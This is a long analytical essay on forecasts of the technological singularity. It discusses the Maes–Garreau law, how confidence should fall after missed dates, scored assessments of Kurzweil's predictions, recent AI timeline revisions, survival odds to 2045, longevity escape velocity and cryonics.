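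The collection has faults. Katja Grace of AI Impacts showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016) that another of the paper's findings, that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, came from misreading a spreadsheet column. The column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The lifespan test did not use that column, but Grace also found that several people, including Brooks, Kurzweil and Good, appeared more than once, which makes the collection less informative than its size suggests.

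A more basic problem is that all these tests used predictions of human-level AI. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that the supposed cause is a wish to avoid death, and that a machine as intelligent as a person would not directly save anyone, though mind uploading or a singularity might. The law could therefore be false for the event Armstrong and Sotala studied but true for the one Maes studied.

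Whether Kurzweil's forecasts fit the law depends partly on which event is counted. He was born in 1948, so on Sotala's assumption he would die in 2028. His date for human-level AI, 2029, is one year later and would count as a clear case of the law, but his date for the singularity, 2045, is too late to count. On Kelly's assumption that people live to 100, both dates fall within his lifetime.

### Why a date within one's lifetime proves little

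A young person can hardly avoid predicting AI within their lifetime unless they think it is very far away. In Sotala's data, younger people were indeed more likely to expect AI before they died. Anybody with good reason to think AI is close is also likely to predict it within their lifetime.

The table shows how much a predicted date within the predictor's lifetime should raise the suspicion of bias. The assumptions are that people live to 80, a quarter of predictors are biased, biased predictors always name a year before their own death, and unbiased predictors ignore their age. Half of the unbiased predictors expect the event within 30 years in one case and within 10 in the other, with later dates tailing off at a constant rate.

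| Age of the predictor | Chance of bias if the typical honest estimate is 30 years | Chance of bias if it is 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 per cent | 25 per cent |
| 50 | 40 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 70 | 62 per cent | 40 per cent |

For a 25-year-old, the date barely changes the original 25 per cent. The date is the strongest evidence of bias when the predictor is old and the honest estimate is distant. As evidence for near dates accumulates, this test for bias gets weaker, because honest predictors also name years they will live to see.

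Selection can produce the same pattern even if nobody adjusts an estimate. People who expect AI soon have more reason to talk about it in public. When AI Impacts compared public predictions with surveys of similar groups, the surveys gave dates about a decade later, although the comparison was rough and two of the seven surveys accounted for much of the difference. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* also argues that experts probably expect AI too soon because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and it puts such effects at decades. These optimists' dates may therefore be too early for a reason unrelated to their own deaths.

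Surveys are a better way to look for an effect of age, because they can include people who would never have announced a date. AI Impacts' comparison groups people by field, such as AI researchers and futurists, not by age. To test for the effect well, researchers would choose participants without regard to their views, record their ages and ask how likely they think the event is in each period. Kelly's critic proposed much the same, partly because a single year cannot represent the view of someone who spreads their probability over a century.

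Armstrong and Sotala found more support for a different pattern, in which people predict AI about twenty years ahead. Of the 95 predictions, 34 were for AI to arrive in 16 to 25 years. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their career. Almost everyone under sixty can also expect to live another twenty years, so a date chosen for professional credit could easily be mistaken for one chosen out of a wish to survive.

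Kelly himself suggested a cause that involves neither. He thought people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths, so they place their predictions in the part of the future they can picture. He noted that forecasts of several large changes, including the peak of the world's population, converged on 2040, when most baby boomers would be dead. But demographers calculate the population peak from birth and death rates, and the 2019 United Nations projection had moved it to around 2100. A date can match a generation's lifespan by accident and stop matching when new data arrive.

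### From motive to falsehood

If a good survey showed that advocates choose dates to suit their lifespans, that would explain why they believe in those dates, but it would not make the dates wrong. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is a mistake philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

In *Flesh and Machines*, the book that describes Maes's talk, Brooks (2002) uses the argument from motive against both sides. He thinks people who deny that machines could be conscious want to keep humans special, which he calls "tribalism". If a motive were enough to refute a belief, his book would refute both the hope that people can live on in machines and the claim that machines can never have minds.

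The philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word, and concluded that no computer could understand Chinese either. Brooks suspects that Searle is afraid to credit a machine with consciousness. But he also has a better argument, which readers can judge without knowing anything about Searle's fears. He replies that the man is only one component, like a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole system understands nothing.

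A motive does matter when the only evidence is somebody's word. Suppose a reader gives a singularity by 2045 a 10 per cent chance, and then hears that an expert expects one. If the expert would say so 60 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent of the time when it was false, the reader should raise the figure to 25 per cent. If the expert wants a singularity so much that they would say so either way, the figure should stay at 10 per cent, because their prediction is not evidence for or against one.

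By the same reasoning, predictions that go against the predictor's own hopes deserve extra weight. Scott Aaronson, for example, shared many of Kurzweil's hopes but gave a more distant date, which wishful thinking can't explain. Such an estimate can still be poor for other reasons.

Most AI forecasts depend on judgement at some point. Armstrong and Sotala note that forecasters get almost no feedback on their accuracy, that some openly base their dates on feelings, and that even a forecast based on computer speed needs someone to decide why speed is what matters. For predictions by non-experts, they recommend imagining a different author, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. If the change makes the prediction more or less convincing, the reader has been relying on the author rather than the argument.

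The test works well on Kurzweil's forecast. Chip prices don't depend on his motives, and the error in his 2001 equations would be an error whoever made it. But he never justified his threshold for the singularity, so a reader who accepts 2045 is trusting his judgement on that point, and his wish to see the event is a reason to trust it less. Anyone can check the machines on his chart, but a hopeful author may pick the best machine of each year and leave out the ordinary ones. His motive is a reason to look for such selection, and readers can then use prices to measure how much difference it makes.

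Brooks and Kurzweil disagreed along similar lines. According to Kurzweil's *Review of Flesh and Machines* (2002), Brooks agreed that computers would match the brain's computing power within a couple of decades. So Brooks, who had passed on the joke about lucky timing, accepted the hardware half of the forecast, but he objected that Kurzweil had no prescription for the software. Kurzweil answered with his plan to study the brain. He had no measured trend for that, so hope could affect his estimate much more easily than it could for hardware.

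The research on the Maes–Garreau law should be judged in the same way. The Singularity Institute may have had an interest in clearing singularity forecasters of bias, but its data were public, so Grace was able to find the mistake about experts. Maes's result is more favourable to the sceptics, but the only record of it is one listener's recollection.

### The date and the undated claim

A wish to survive biases predictors toward dates within their lifetimes, so it mainly weakens their testimony about dates. Someone who believes in 2045 only because Kurzweil is confident of it should give his confidence less weight, and may then have little reason to believe in that date. Someone who relies on trends in computing or estimates of research feedback still has that evidence, whatever its weaknesses. Discounting Kurzweil's word also doesn't show that the singularity will come after 2045, because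 the other evidence might favour an earlier year.

The hope of living to see a singularity is much less of a motive for believing the undated claim, because a singularity in 2300 would not save anyone who expects to die in this century. The hope could still have an indirect effect. A person who wants a singularity by 2045 must also believe that one is possible, and may accept poor arguments for that. But readers can assess the arguments for that possibility, including Chalmers's premises, without knowing who made them.

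If every advocate's personal opinion counted for nothing, the undated claim would therefore keep almost all of its support, such as it is.

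## What a missed date shows

If 2045 ends without a singularity, Kurzweil's prediction of one by that year will be false. The claim that one will happen eventually could still be true, but people should be less confident in it, because most who expect a singularity think it has at least some chance of coming by 2045. How much their confidence should fall depends on how large they think that chance is.

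### Updating when the year passes

Suppose someone gives a singularity an 80 per cent chance of ever happening and, if it does happen, a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2045. Their belief then divides into three possibilities:

| Possibility | Chance now | Chance if 2045 passes without a singularity |
|---|---|---|
| A singularity by 2045 | 48 per cent | 0 |
| A singularity after 2045 | 32 per cent | 62 per cent |
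| No singularity, ever | 20 per cent | 38 per cent |

If 2045 ends without a singularity, that rules out the first possibility and leaves a late singularity and none at all in the same ratio as before, 32 to 20. The chance of a late singularity rises from 32 to about 62 per cent. That is now also the chance that a singularity will ever happen, which was 80 per cent before. A believer who says after 2045 that the singularity is late may well be right, but should be less confident that it will happen at all.

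The loss depends on how firmly the person's theory implied the date. If q is the chance of a singularity by 2045, given that one ever happens, a miss multiplies the odds of its ever happening by 1 − q. Starting from 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1, the results are:

| Chance of arrival by 2045, if it ever arrives | Chance that it ever arrives, after a miss |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 78 per cent |
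| 30 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 62 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 29 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 4 per cent |

Someone who accepts Chalmers's "within centuries" and has no strong view about this century belongs near the top of the table, and could keep that view if 2045 passed without a singularity. Someone who says the trends make 2045 practically certain belongs near the bottom. An advocate who impresses an audience by presenting the date as firm can't then treat missing it as a minor detail.

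The chance that a singularity will ever happen should fall gradually as years pass without one, rather than all at once at the end of 2045. If the 60 per cent is spread evenly over the twenty years from 2026, and no singularity has happened by the end of 2035, that chance should already have fallen to 74 per cent.

Other evidence will arrive in those years and could outweigh the missed date. Suppose that machines do most scientific research in 2045, and that this is three times as likely if a singularity is coming later as it is if one never comes. The odds triple from 1.6:1 to 4.8:1, and the chance goes back up to 83 per cent. If computing had instead stood still since 2030, the chance would fall well below 62 per cent.

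Repeated misses should lower the believer's confidence more than one miss does. Suppose the believer sets a new date twenty years ahead after each miss, and each time thinks that, if the singularity is ever going to happen, there is a 60 per cent chance it will happen by that date. The probability that it ever happens should then fall from 80 per cent to 62 after the first miss, 39 after the second and 20 after the third. Someone still at 80 per cent after three misses has ignored the evidence, unless something else has raised the figure.

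A forecast can stay thirty years ahead and still be honest. If an event has a constant 2.3 per cent chance of happening each year, the median wait is thirty years, and it is still thirty years after thirty years without the event. But hardly anyone knows the yearly chance in advance, and a long period without the event is a reason to think the chance is lower than 2.3 per cent, or zero.

### Which assumption failed

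A date usually rests on several assumptions, and a miss shows only that at least one of them was wrong. A forecast for 2045 might require computing to grow at the expected rate, the threshold to be where the forecaster put it, and the software to be ready. If each assumption has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, and the date fails only if at least one of them is false, the chance that all three are true is 51 per cent. After a miss, each assumption's chance of being true falls from 80 to 59 per cent.

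If price data then show that computing did grow as expected, the probability that each of the other two parts is true falls to 44 per cent. So we learn more about a theory from a missed date when its parts have been measured separately. The population formula had almost no separate parts to test, since one equation produced its date of 13 November 2026. The actual population had stopped following that equation's curve long before then.

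Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is harder to refute with a missed date. The law doesn't include a threshold for the singularity, so if 2045 passes without one, he can keep the law and say he set the threshold too low. That could be true, but it would be more convincing if he had said beforehand what would make him give up the law.

### Can anyone test a claim without a date?

Critics of undated claims say that nobody could show them to be false. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observation, and he noted that a statement that merely says something exists doesn't rule out any. "A singularity will happen at some time" has this form. However long people wait, it could still happen later, and if they die out, nobody will be left to observe that it didn't happen.

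Loose wording can make even a dated claim hard to test. In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie wrote that most of Kurzweil's predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable". For example, Kurzweil told an audience in 2005 that computers would disappear by 2010, becoming so small that people would have them in their clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. But he could also have meant that smartphones would take over much of what computers did, and Rennie pointed out that some of Kurzweil's listeners probably already had smartphones in 2005.

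Restricting the law of accelerating returns to information technologies creates another loophole. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), Kurzweil dismisses a joke about razors with ever more blades because shavers "are not (yet) an information technology". The restriction is reasonable, but he has to decide whether a technology qualifies before he knows if it will keep doubling. Otherwise, a technology could count as an information technology only while it keeps doubling, and the law could never fail.

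The best reply to the charge is that people can test the reasons for expecting a singularity, even if they can't test the bare claim. Computing per dollar is the easiest to test. From the end of 2025 to the end of 2035, it would rise about 5-fold if it grew linearly at its recent pace, about 60-fold if it kept doubling every 1.7 years, and more than 4,000-fold on Kurzweil's 2001 formula. These figures are far enough apart for ordinary price data to distinguish them.

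Returns to research, r, can also be tested, at least in principle. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Under Chan and colleagues' central values, each doubling of software efficiency takes about three-quarters as long as the one before, so the fourth takes less than half as long as the first. If the feedback were too weak by the same margin, the fourth would take more than twice as long as the first. Someone inside a laboratory could tell which was happening after only a few doublings.

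The table below states in advance what each of several possible observations would count against. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and an advocate who prefers others can name them now.

| Observation | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| No machine passes a strict Turing test until 2040 | Kurzweil's date of 2029 |
| Computing per dollar keeps doubling every 1.7 years until 2035 | His accelerating curve and the dates based on it, but not steady exponential growth |
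| Computing per dollar rises less than tenfold between 2025 and 2035, though chipmakers spend more and more on research | Accelerating returns in computing |
| A way of making chips reaches its limit, and nothing restores exponential growth for twenty years | The claim that a new paradigm replaces each exhausted one |
| AI does nearly all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, and each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last | The feedback behind a rapid intelligence explosion |
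| A century after machines match an average person, none surpasses the most intelligent one, and nothing has stopped people from trying | Chalmers's undated argument |

Only the first row is purely about a schedule. A determined believer could accept all six failures and still claim that the singularity will happen eventually, but none of the original arguments would support that claim.

### A test that outsiders cannot yet run

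In November 2026, METR published evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by test scores, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He adds that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop further acceleration.

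This is evidence against the view that AI contributes nothing to its own improvement. It does not show that r is above 1, because AI assistance could double the pace once and then help less and less. Readers would need the data on bottlenecks to settle the matter, but Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks from the public version. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the withheld evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors.

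Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks test scores are the wrong evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), he looks at the length of the tasks that AI completes with 80 per cent success in real work at OpenAI. Between June and October 2026, this length grew much more slowly than test-based forecasts had implied. His point doesn't contradict METR's, since AI could improve quickly on well-specified tests and slowly on messy work. But progress on messy work matters more for a singularity that is supposed to transform human affairs.

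### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has attached dates to enough predictions for people to score them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Stuart Armstrong, who also tested the Maes–Garreau law, organised assessments of the predictions for 2009 and 2019.

*Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) divided Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them through Youtopia, a site for volunteers. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* (2020), 24 of the 34 people who took part rated every statement, and the whole group made 3,078 judgements. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 twice.

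| Assessors | Year predicted | Statements | Right or mostly right | Undecided or partly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94 per cent | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86 per cent | 12 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42 per cent | 12 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30 per cent | 13 per cent | 57 per cent |
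| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24 per cent | 10 per cent | 67 per cent |

Even the number of predictions is in dispute, with counts of 108, 147 and 172 from the same pages. Splitting a sentence can change the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true. The conventional roads earned full credit because the assessors' instructions, included in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, were not to mark a prediction down for being trivial.

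Kurzweil counts 12 of the 147 predictions as "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years, and he argues that he had made his predictions by decade. But these account for only 8 of his 86 percentage points. He and the volunteers disagree mainly about what the wording of the predictions meant. For example, he had predicted that computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counts this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore small music players as pins. IEEE Spectrum quotes more of the passage, in which he also expected people typically to have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies.

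Armstrong called Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He thought even 30 per cent accuracy was much better than chance because the predictions were specific, but nobody has a good figure for chance. The programmer Dan Luu scored several other futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3 per cent, but he used a different method, so his result can't be compared with Armstrong's.

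The 2019 predictions were least accurate about virtual reality. Every assessor who rated them agreed that five were false, including a fully convincing artificial sense of touch and routine phone calls with three-dimensional images. The most accurate prediction was that an underclass would still exist, which is weak evidence of how fast technology advances.

Kurzweil's defenders can reply that he is right about what will happen but expects it too soon. Some of his predictions support this reply. He expected people to use translating telephones commonly by 2009, and a reader of Armstrong's first post observed that translation apps became good enough for ordinary conversation only in the late 2010s. Other predictions don't support it, at least not yet. Kurzweil expected chips made of carbon nanotubes by 2019, and in 2020 the same reader thought they were still a long way off.

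A later assessment could help decide between the two explanations. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 should be mostly true in 2029 if he is always about a decade early, or in 2039 if everything takes twice as long as he expects. If everything does take twice as long, his human-level machines would arrive around 2059, thirty years late, and his 2005 prediction of the singularity would come true around 2085. But many of his predictions are about technologies that are likely to stay in wide use once adopted, so their score is unlikely to fall with time. A rising score would therefore be weak evidence for his theory unless it rose at about the rate that one of these patterns implies.

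### The 2029 bet

Since 1999, Kurzweil has given 2029 as the date for a machine that can pass as a person. In 1990 he had put it at around 2020, according to History of Information's *Alan Turing's Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*.

In 2002 Kurzweil bet Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, $20,000 on the later date, with the money going to the winner's chosen charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out rules that are much stricter than most of his predictions. Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the people. Kurzweil wins if a computer does both by the end of 2029.

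Kurzweil has already turned down one chance to claim success, so Rennie's complaint about loopholes doesn't apply in that case. In 2014 the organisers of a different contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) notes that Kurzweil found the program lacking, published a conversation with it and expected a long period of dubious claims.

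The bet tests the year more than the trend. If the first machine passes in 2032, Kurzweil will lose, although his 1999 forecast will have been only three years off. If one passes in 2028, he will win, and his judgement about machines will deserve more trust. But the result will not show that his threshold for the singularity is right, because that threshold is an amount of computing power, which the test does not measure.

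In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, gave Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance in answer to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. On the same site, the median date for a "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, with a quarter of the probability after October 2033. So users thought that test considerably less likely by 2030, either because it is harder or because different people answered the two questions.

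### Forecasts that move in both directions

An honest forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision. In the example with 2045, there is a 48 per cent chance that the believer's 80 per cent will rise to 100 and a 52 per cent chance that it will fall to 62. The weighted average is 80, where it began. Anyone who knows that they will be less confident next year should be less confident now. (Dates behave a little differently, because each uneventful year rules out the earliest ones and so tends to push the median back.)

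The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its dates both earlier and later in less than two years. Its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027. The group considered that the most likely year, but its median dates were later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing the scenario. A 2027 without an intelligence explosion would therefore have refuted the scenario but been only modest evidence against the forecasters' beliefs.

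AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. In January 2026, the news site tportal reported in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* that the AI apocalypse had been postponed, and gave the new date for superintelligence as about 2034. The forecasts moved earlier three months after the model came out, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

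METR's report prompted a larger change. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given such AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

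This was a big revision in response to a report whose most important evidence was secret. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (thezvi, 2026), agreed with the direction of the revision but put the chance for 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. He thought many people were catching up with evidence they should have considered months before. He also pointed out that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot, which is a reason to expect more large revisions in either direction.

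Researchers' answers to surveys have shifted by even more years, though their dates are much further off. AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers nearly the same questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) as in its 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the answers are comparable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the date by which researchers gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a single year. The equivalent date for the full automation of every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 dates for these two events are 69 years apart, although the events sound almost the same.

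The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert's date was 2050, assuming such AI arrives before 2100. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, said 2047.

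| Who was asked | Event | Median or most likely date | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027 | November 2026 |
| Metaculus users | "Weakly general" AI, which passes a set of tests that includes a simple Turing test | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus users | A machine passes a long, adversarial Turing test | May 2029 | October 2025 |
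| Metaculus users | "General" AI, which must also direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 | October 2023 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI beats top professionals at all mainly non-physical work | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts' researchers | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 | October 2023 |

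None of these questions is about the singularity itself. The events near the top could happen on schedule and lead only to fast progress in software. The one at the bottom could come decades after a singularity, if people were slow to build the robots. Getting one of these dates right or wrong therefore doesn't show whether a forecast of the singularity's date is right.

The AI Futures Project's forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The condition is fair because the group stated it in advance and outsiders can usually see whether a government or a company has stopped work. But OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. If they pause training again and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the group and its critics will disagree about whether the forecast was wrong or its condition wasn't met. They could avoid much of that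 argument by agreeing now on how long a pause must last to count.

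## What the date means for people who hope to live to see it

The deaths of I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge don't affect whether or when a singularity happens. Good's forecast ran to the end of the twentieth century, and he lived until 2009, when he was 92. Vinge's forecast runs to 2030, but he died in 2024, aged 79.

The date matters to advocates because many of them expect a singularity to end ageing or let them copy their minds into machines. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly described this hope as a bridge and said the trick was to stay alive until people could cross it. He admitted that he shared the hope.

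Not every advocate expected the singularity to rescue people. In notes from 1998, which the writer James Barrat later quoted, I. J. Good suspected that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to human extinction.

Max More, a philosopher who later ran the cryonics company Alcor, was open about his personal stake in the date. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), he guessed the singularity would come around the middle of the century, when he would be in his 80s or 90s, and hoped he was being "unduly pessimistic". He also worried about people who neither exercised nor ate well because they trusted medicine to cure ageing in time. A mistaken date harms these people, since someone who neglects their health because they expect a cure in 2045 may not live until 2055.

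### The chance of reaching 2045

Kurzweil is 78 and would turn 97 in 2045. At the 2023 American death rates in the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, a man of 78 has about a 6 per cent chance of reaching 97, and a woman of 78 has about an 11 per cent chance.

This is a period life table, which uses the 2023 death rate at each age for all future years. It also averages over the whole population, including people who are poor or already ill. Kurzweil is wealthy and takes unusual care of his health. If his death rate were half the average at every age, his chance of survival would be about 24 per cent, because halving death rates replaces the chance of survival with its square root.

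The table also leaves out future medical progress, which Kurzweil is counting on. The Social Security Administration (2016) describes another kind of table, the cohort table, which projects how many people born in a given year will survive and can include expected improvements. But these are ordinary improvements, and Kurzweil expects much larger ones.

### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil's plan for reaching the singularity relies on future medicine as well as today's. In *Fantastic Voyage* (2004), written with the doctor Terry Grossman, he described three bridges. Diet, exercise, supplements and existing treatments would keep people alive until biotechnology could slow or reverse ageing, and biotechnology would keep them alive until microscopic robots could repair their bodies.

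The decisive point on this route is longevity escape velocity, when medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. Suppose a woman can expect to live ten more years. If medicine adds four months for every year she lives, she loses eight months a year, and her ten years last 15. If it adds six months, they last 20. If it adds twelve, her remaining life expectancy never falls.

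In his latest dated statement, at a talk at MIT in October 2025, Kurzweil said that "by roughly 2032" scientific progress will give people back an entire year for each year they live through, according to MIT News. Many outlets reported the same forecast in mid-2026, including Business Today in *Could today's 40-year-olds live forever* (2026). Switzer's *Legendary futurist predicts the ‘end of ageing’* noted that the claim wasn't new and had spread through a video clip.

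Ray Kurzweil has already missed an earlier milestone for reversing his own aging. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that in 2009 he expected technology to be able to return him to a biological age of 40 by 2024. He was 76 in 2024, and nothing suggests that technology had made him biologically younger to that extent.

Escape velocity also protects an old person less than the name implies. Kurzweil will be 84 in 2032, and on the 2023 table a man of 84 has an 8.3 per cent chance of dying within a year. If medicine then cancelled one year of ageing per year, his risk would stop rising but would remain at 8.3 per cent, and he would have about a 32 per cent chance of surviving the next 13 years. Since he has a 69 per cent chance of reaching 2032, his overall chance of reaching 2045 would be about 22 per cent. To do much better, he needs medicine that makes him younger. If he had the death rate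 of a man of 40 from 2032 onwards, his chance of reaching 2045 would be 66 per cent.

The next table shows what happens if escape velocity comes at other times.

| Escape velocity reached | Kurzweil's age | Chance that he is alive then | Yearly risk of death if ageing merely stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 81 | 86 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 2032 | 84 | 69 per cent | 8 per cent |
| 2037 | 89 | 40 per cent | 14 per cent |
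| 2042 | 94 | 15 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 2047 | 99 | 3 per cent | 35 per cent |

His survival therefore depends much more on this milestone than on the singularity. If medicine restored him in 2032 to the health of a 20-year-old and kept him there, he would have about a 95 per cent chance of living from then until 2100, so he could easily see a singularity that came 55 years late. If the singularity arrived on time in 2045 but medicine had made no special progress before then, he would probably be dead. Even if he were alive, he would be 97, with a 31 per cent chance of dying within the year, and the new machines might take longer than that to develop a treatment.

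A younger person may live to see the singularity even if it arrives much later than predicted. On the same table, a man who is 40 today has a 68 per cent chance of living until 2060, almost the same as Kurzweil's chance of living until 2032.

### Recent gains in life expectancy

Historical progress has been well below escape velocity. James Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest rose by almost three months a year for 160 years. Escape velocity requires at least four times that rate. Much of the historical gain also came from preventing deaths in childhood, which doesn't help a person of 78.

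In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that improvements in life expectancy had slowed since 1990 in the eight countries with the longest-lived populations, as well as in Hong Kong and the United States. They thought that no more than about 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men were likely to reach 100, unless medicine could markedly slow ageing itself.

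Kurzweil expects medicine to meet that last condition, so the past trend can't refute him. But death rates don't yet show an approach to escape velocity. If escape velocity is only about six years away, the yearly gain in life expectancy has to rise several-fold almost at once.

One or two good years wouldn't be enough evidence of escape velocity, as recent American figures illustrate. The Florida Department of Children and Families' *Life Expectancy Table* reproduces the official table for 2021, when a boy of 15 could expect to live another 59.2 years. In the 2023 table, a boy of 17 could expect another 59.5. These boys had passed escape velocity on paper, since they were two years older and had more years left to expect. But this happened mainly because far fewer people were dying of Covid-19, and that kind of progress can't continue once the pandemic is over.

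Kurzweil thinks AI will speed up medical progress, partly because he expects simulated "digital trials" to replace medical trials on people. If that happened, a treatment could reach patients years sooner. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then take more time to reach patients around the world. Researchers would also need to check simulated trials against results in real people before trusting them, which would be unusually slow for a treatment meant to add thirty years of life.

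### Cryonics as a hedge

People who expect to die before the singularity can sign up for cryonics. Cryonics companies store legally dead people at around −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kurzweil has arranged for Alcor to store him if he doesn't live long enough.

For cryonics to work, all of these must happen:

1. A team reaches the person soon enough after death and cools them properly.
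2. The procedure preserves whatever in the brain holds memory and personality.
3. An organisation keeps the body or brain cold for the entire wait.
4. People or machines develop a way to revive the person, or to rebuild their mind in another form.
5. Somebody chooses to use it on them.

If the method is to copy the mind, the copy must also count as the same person, and philosophers disagree about whether it would. Anyone who thinks it would only be a replica would expect to gain nothing from being copied.

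The third condition gets harder to meet the longer the wait. It works like the earlier formula for surviving the wait for a singularity, with the yearly chance that storage fails in place of the chance of extinction. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all the other conditions hold, whatever the wait. (The figure is only an illustration, and nobody has the data to calculate a real one.) The overall chance of revival is then:

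| Wait | Storage fails with 0.1 per cent chance a year | Storage fails with 1 per cent chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 9.5 per cent | 6.1 per cent |
| 100 years | 9.0 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
| 200 years | 8.2 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 500 years | 6.1 per cent | 0.07 per cent |

Someone relying on diet and exercise to reach the singularity would not survive a century's delay, but the delay would matter little to someone in reliable cryonic storage. Cryonics therefore makes the date much less important, but only for people who believe that the singularity will happen eventually, or at least that revival will become possible without it. If neither ever happens, the people in storage will remain there until the storage fails.

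James Bedford, the first person frozen in the hope of later revival, died in 1967, and Alcor still stores his body. Most of the others frozen in those early years thawed after relatives stopped paying or organisations ran out of money. Companies now collect the money in advance and put part of it into funds for long-term care. This should lower the yearly risk that storage fails, but none of these arrangements has lasted a century.

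The main scientific dispute is over the second condition. Ordinary freezing forms ice that tears cells apart, so modern companies replace the blood with chemicals that let tissue harden like glass. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported storing rat kidneys in this state for up to 100 days, then warming and transplanting them successfully. A human brain is far larger, and the chemicals may not reach all of it, especially hours after death. Nobody has revived a person, or any other mammal, after long storage at these temperatures.

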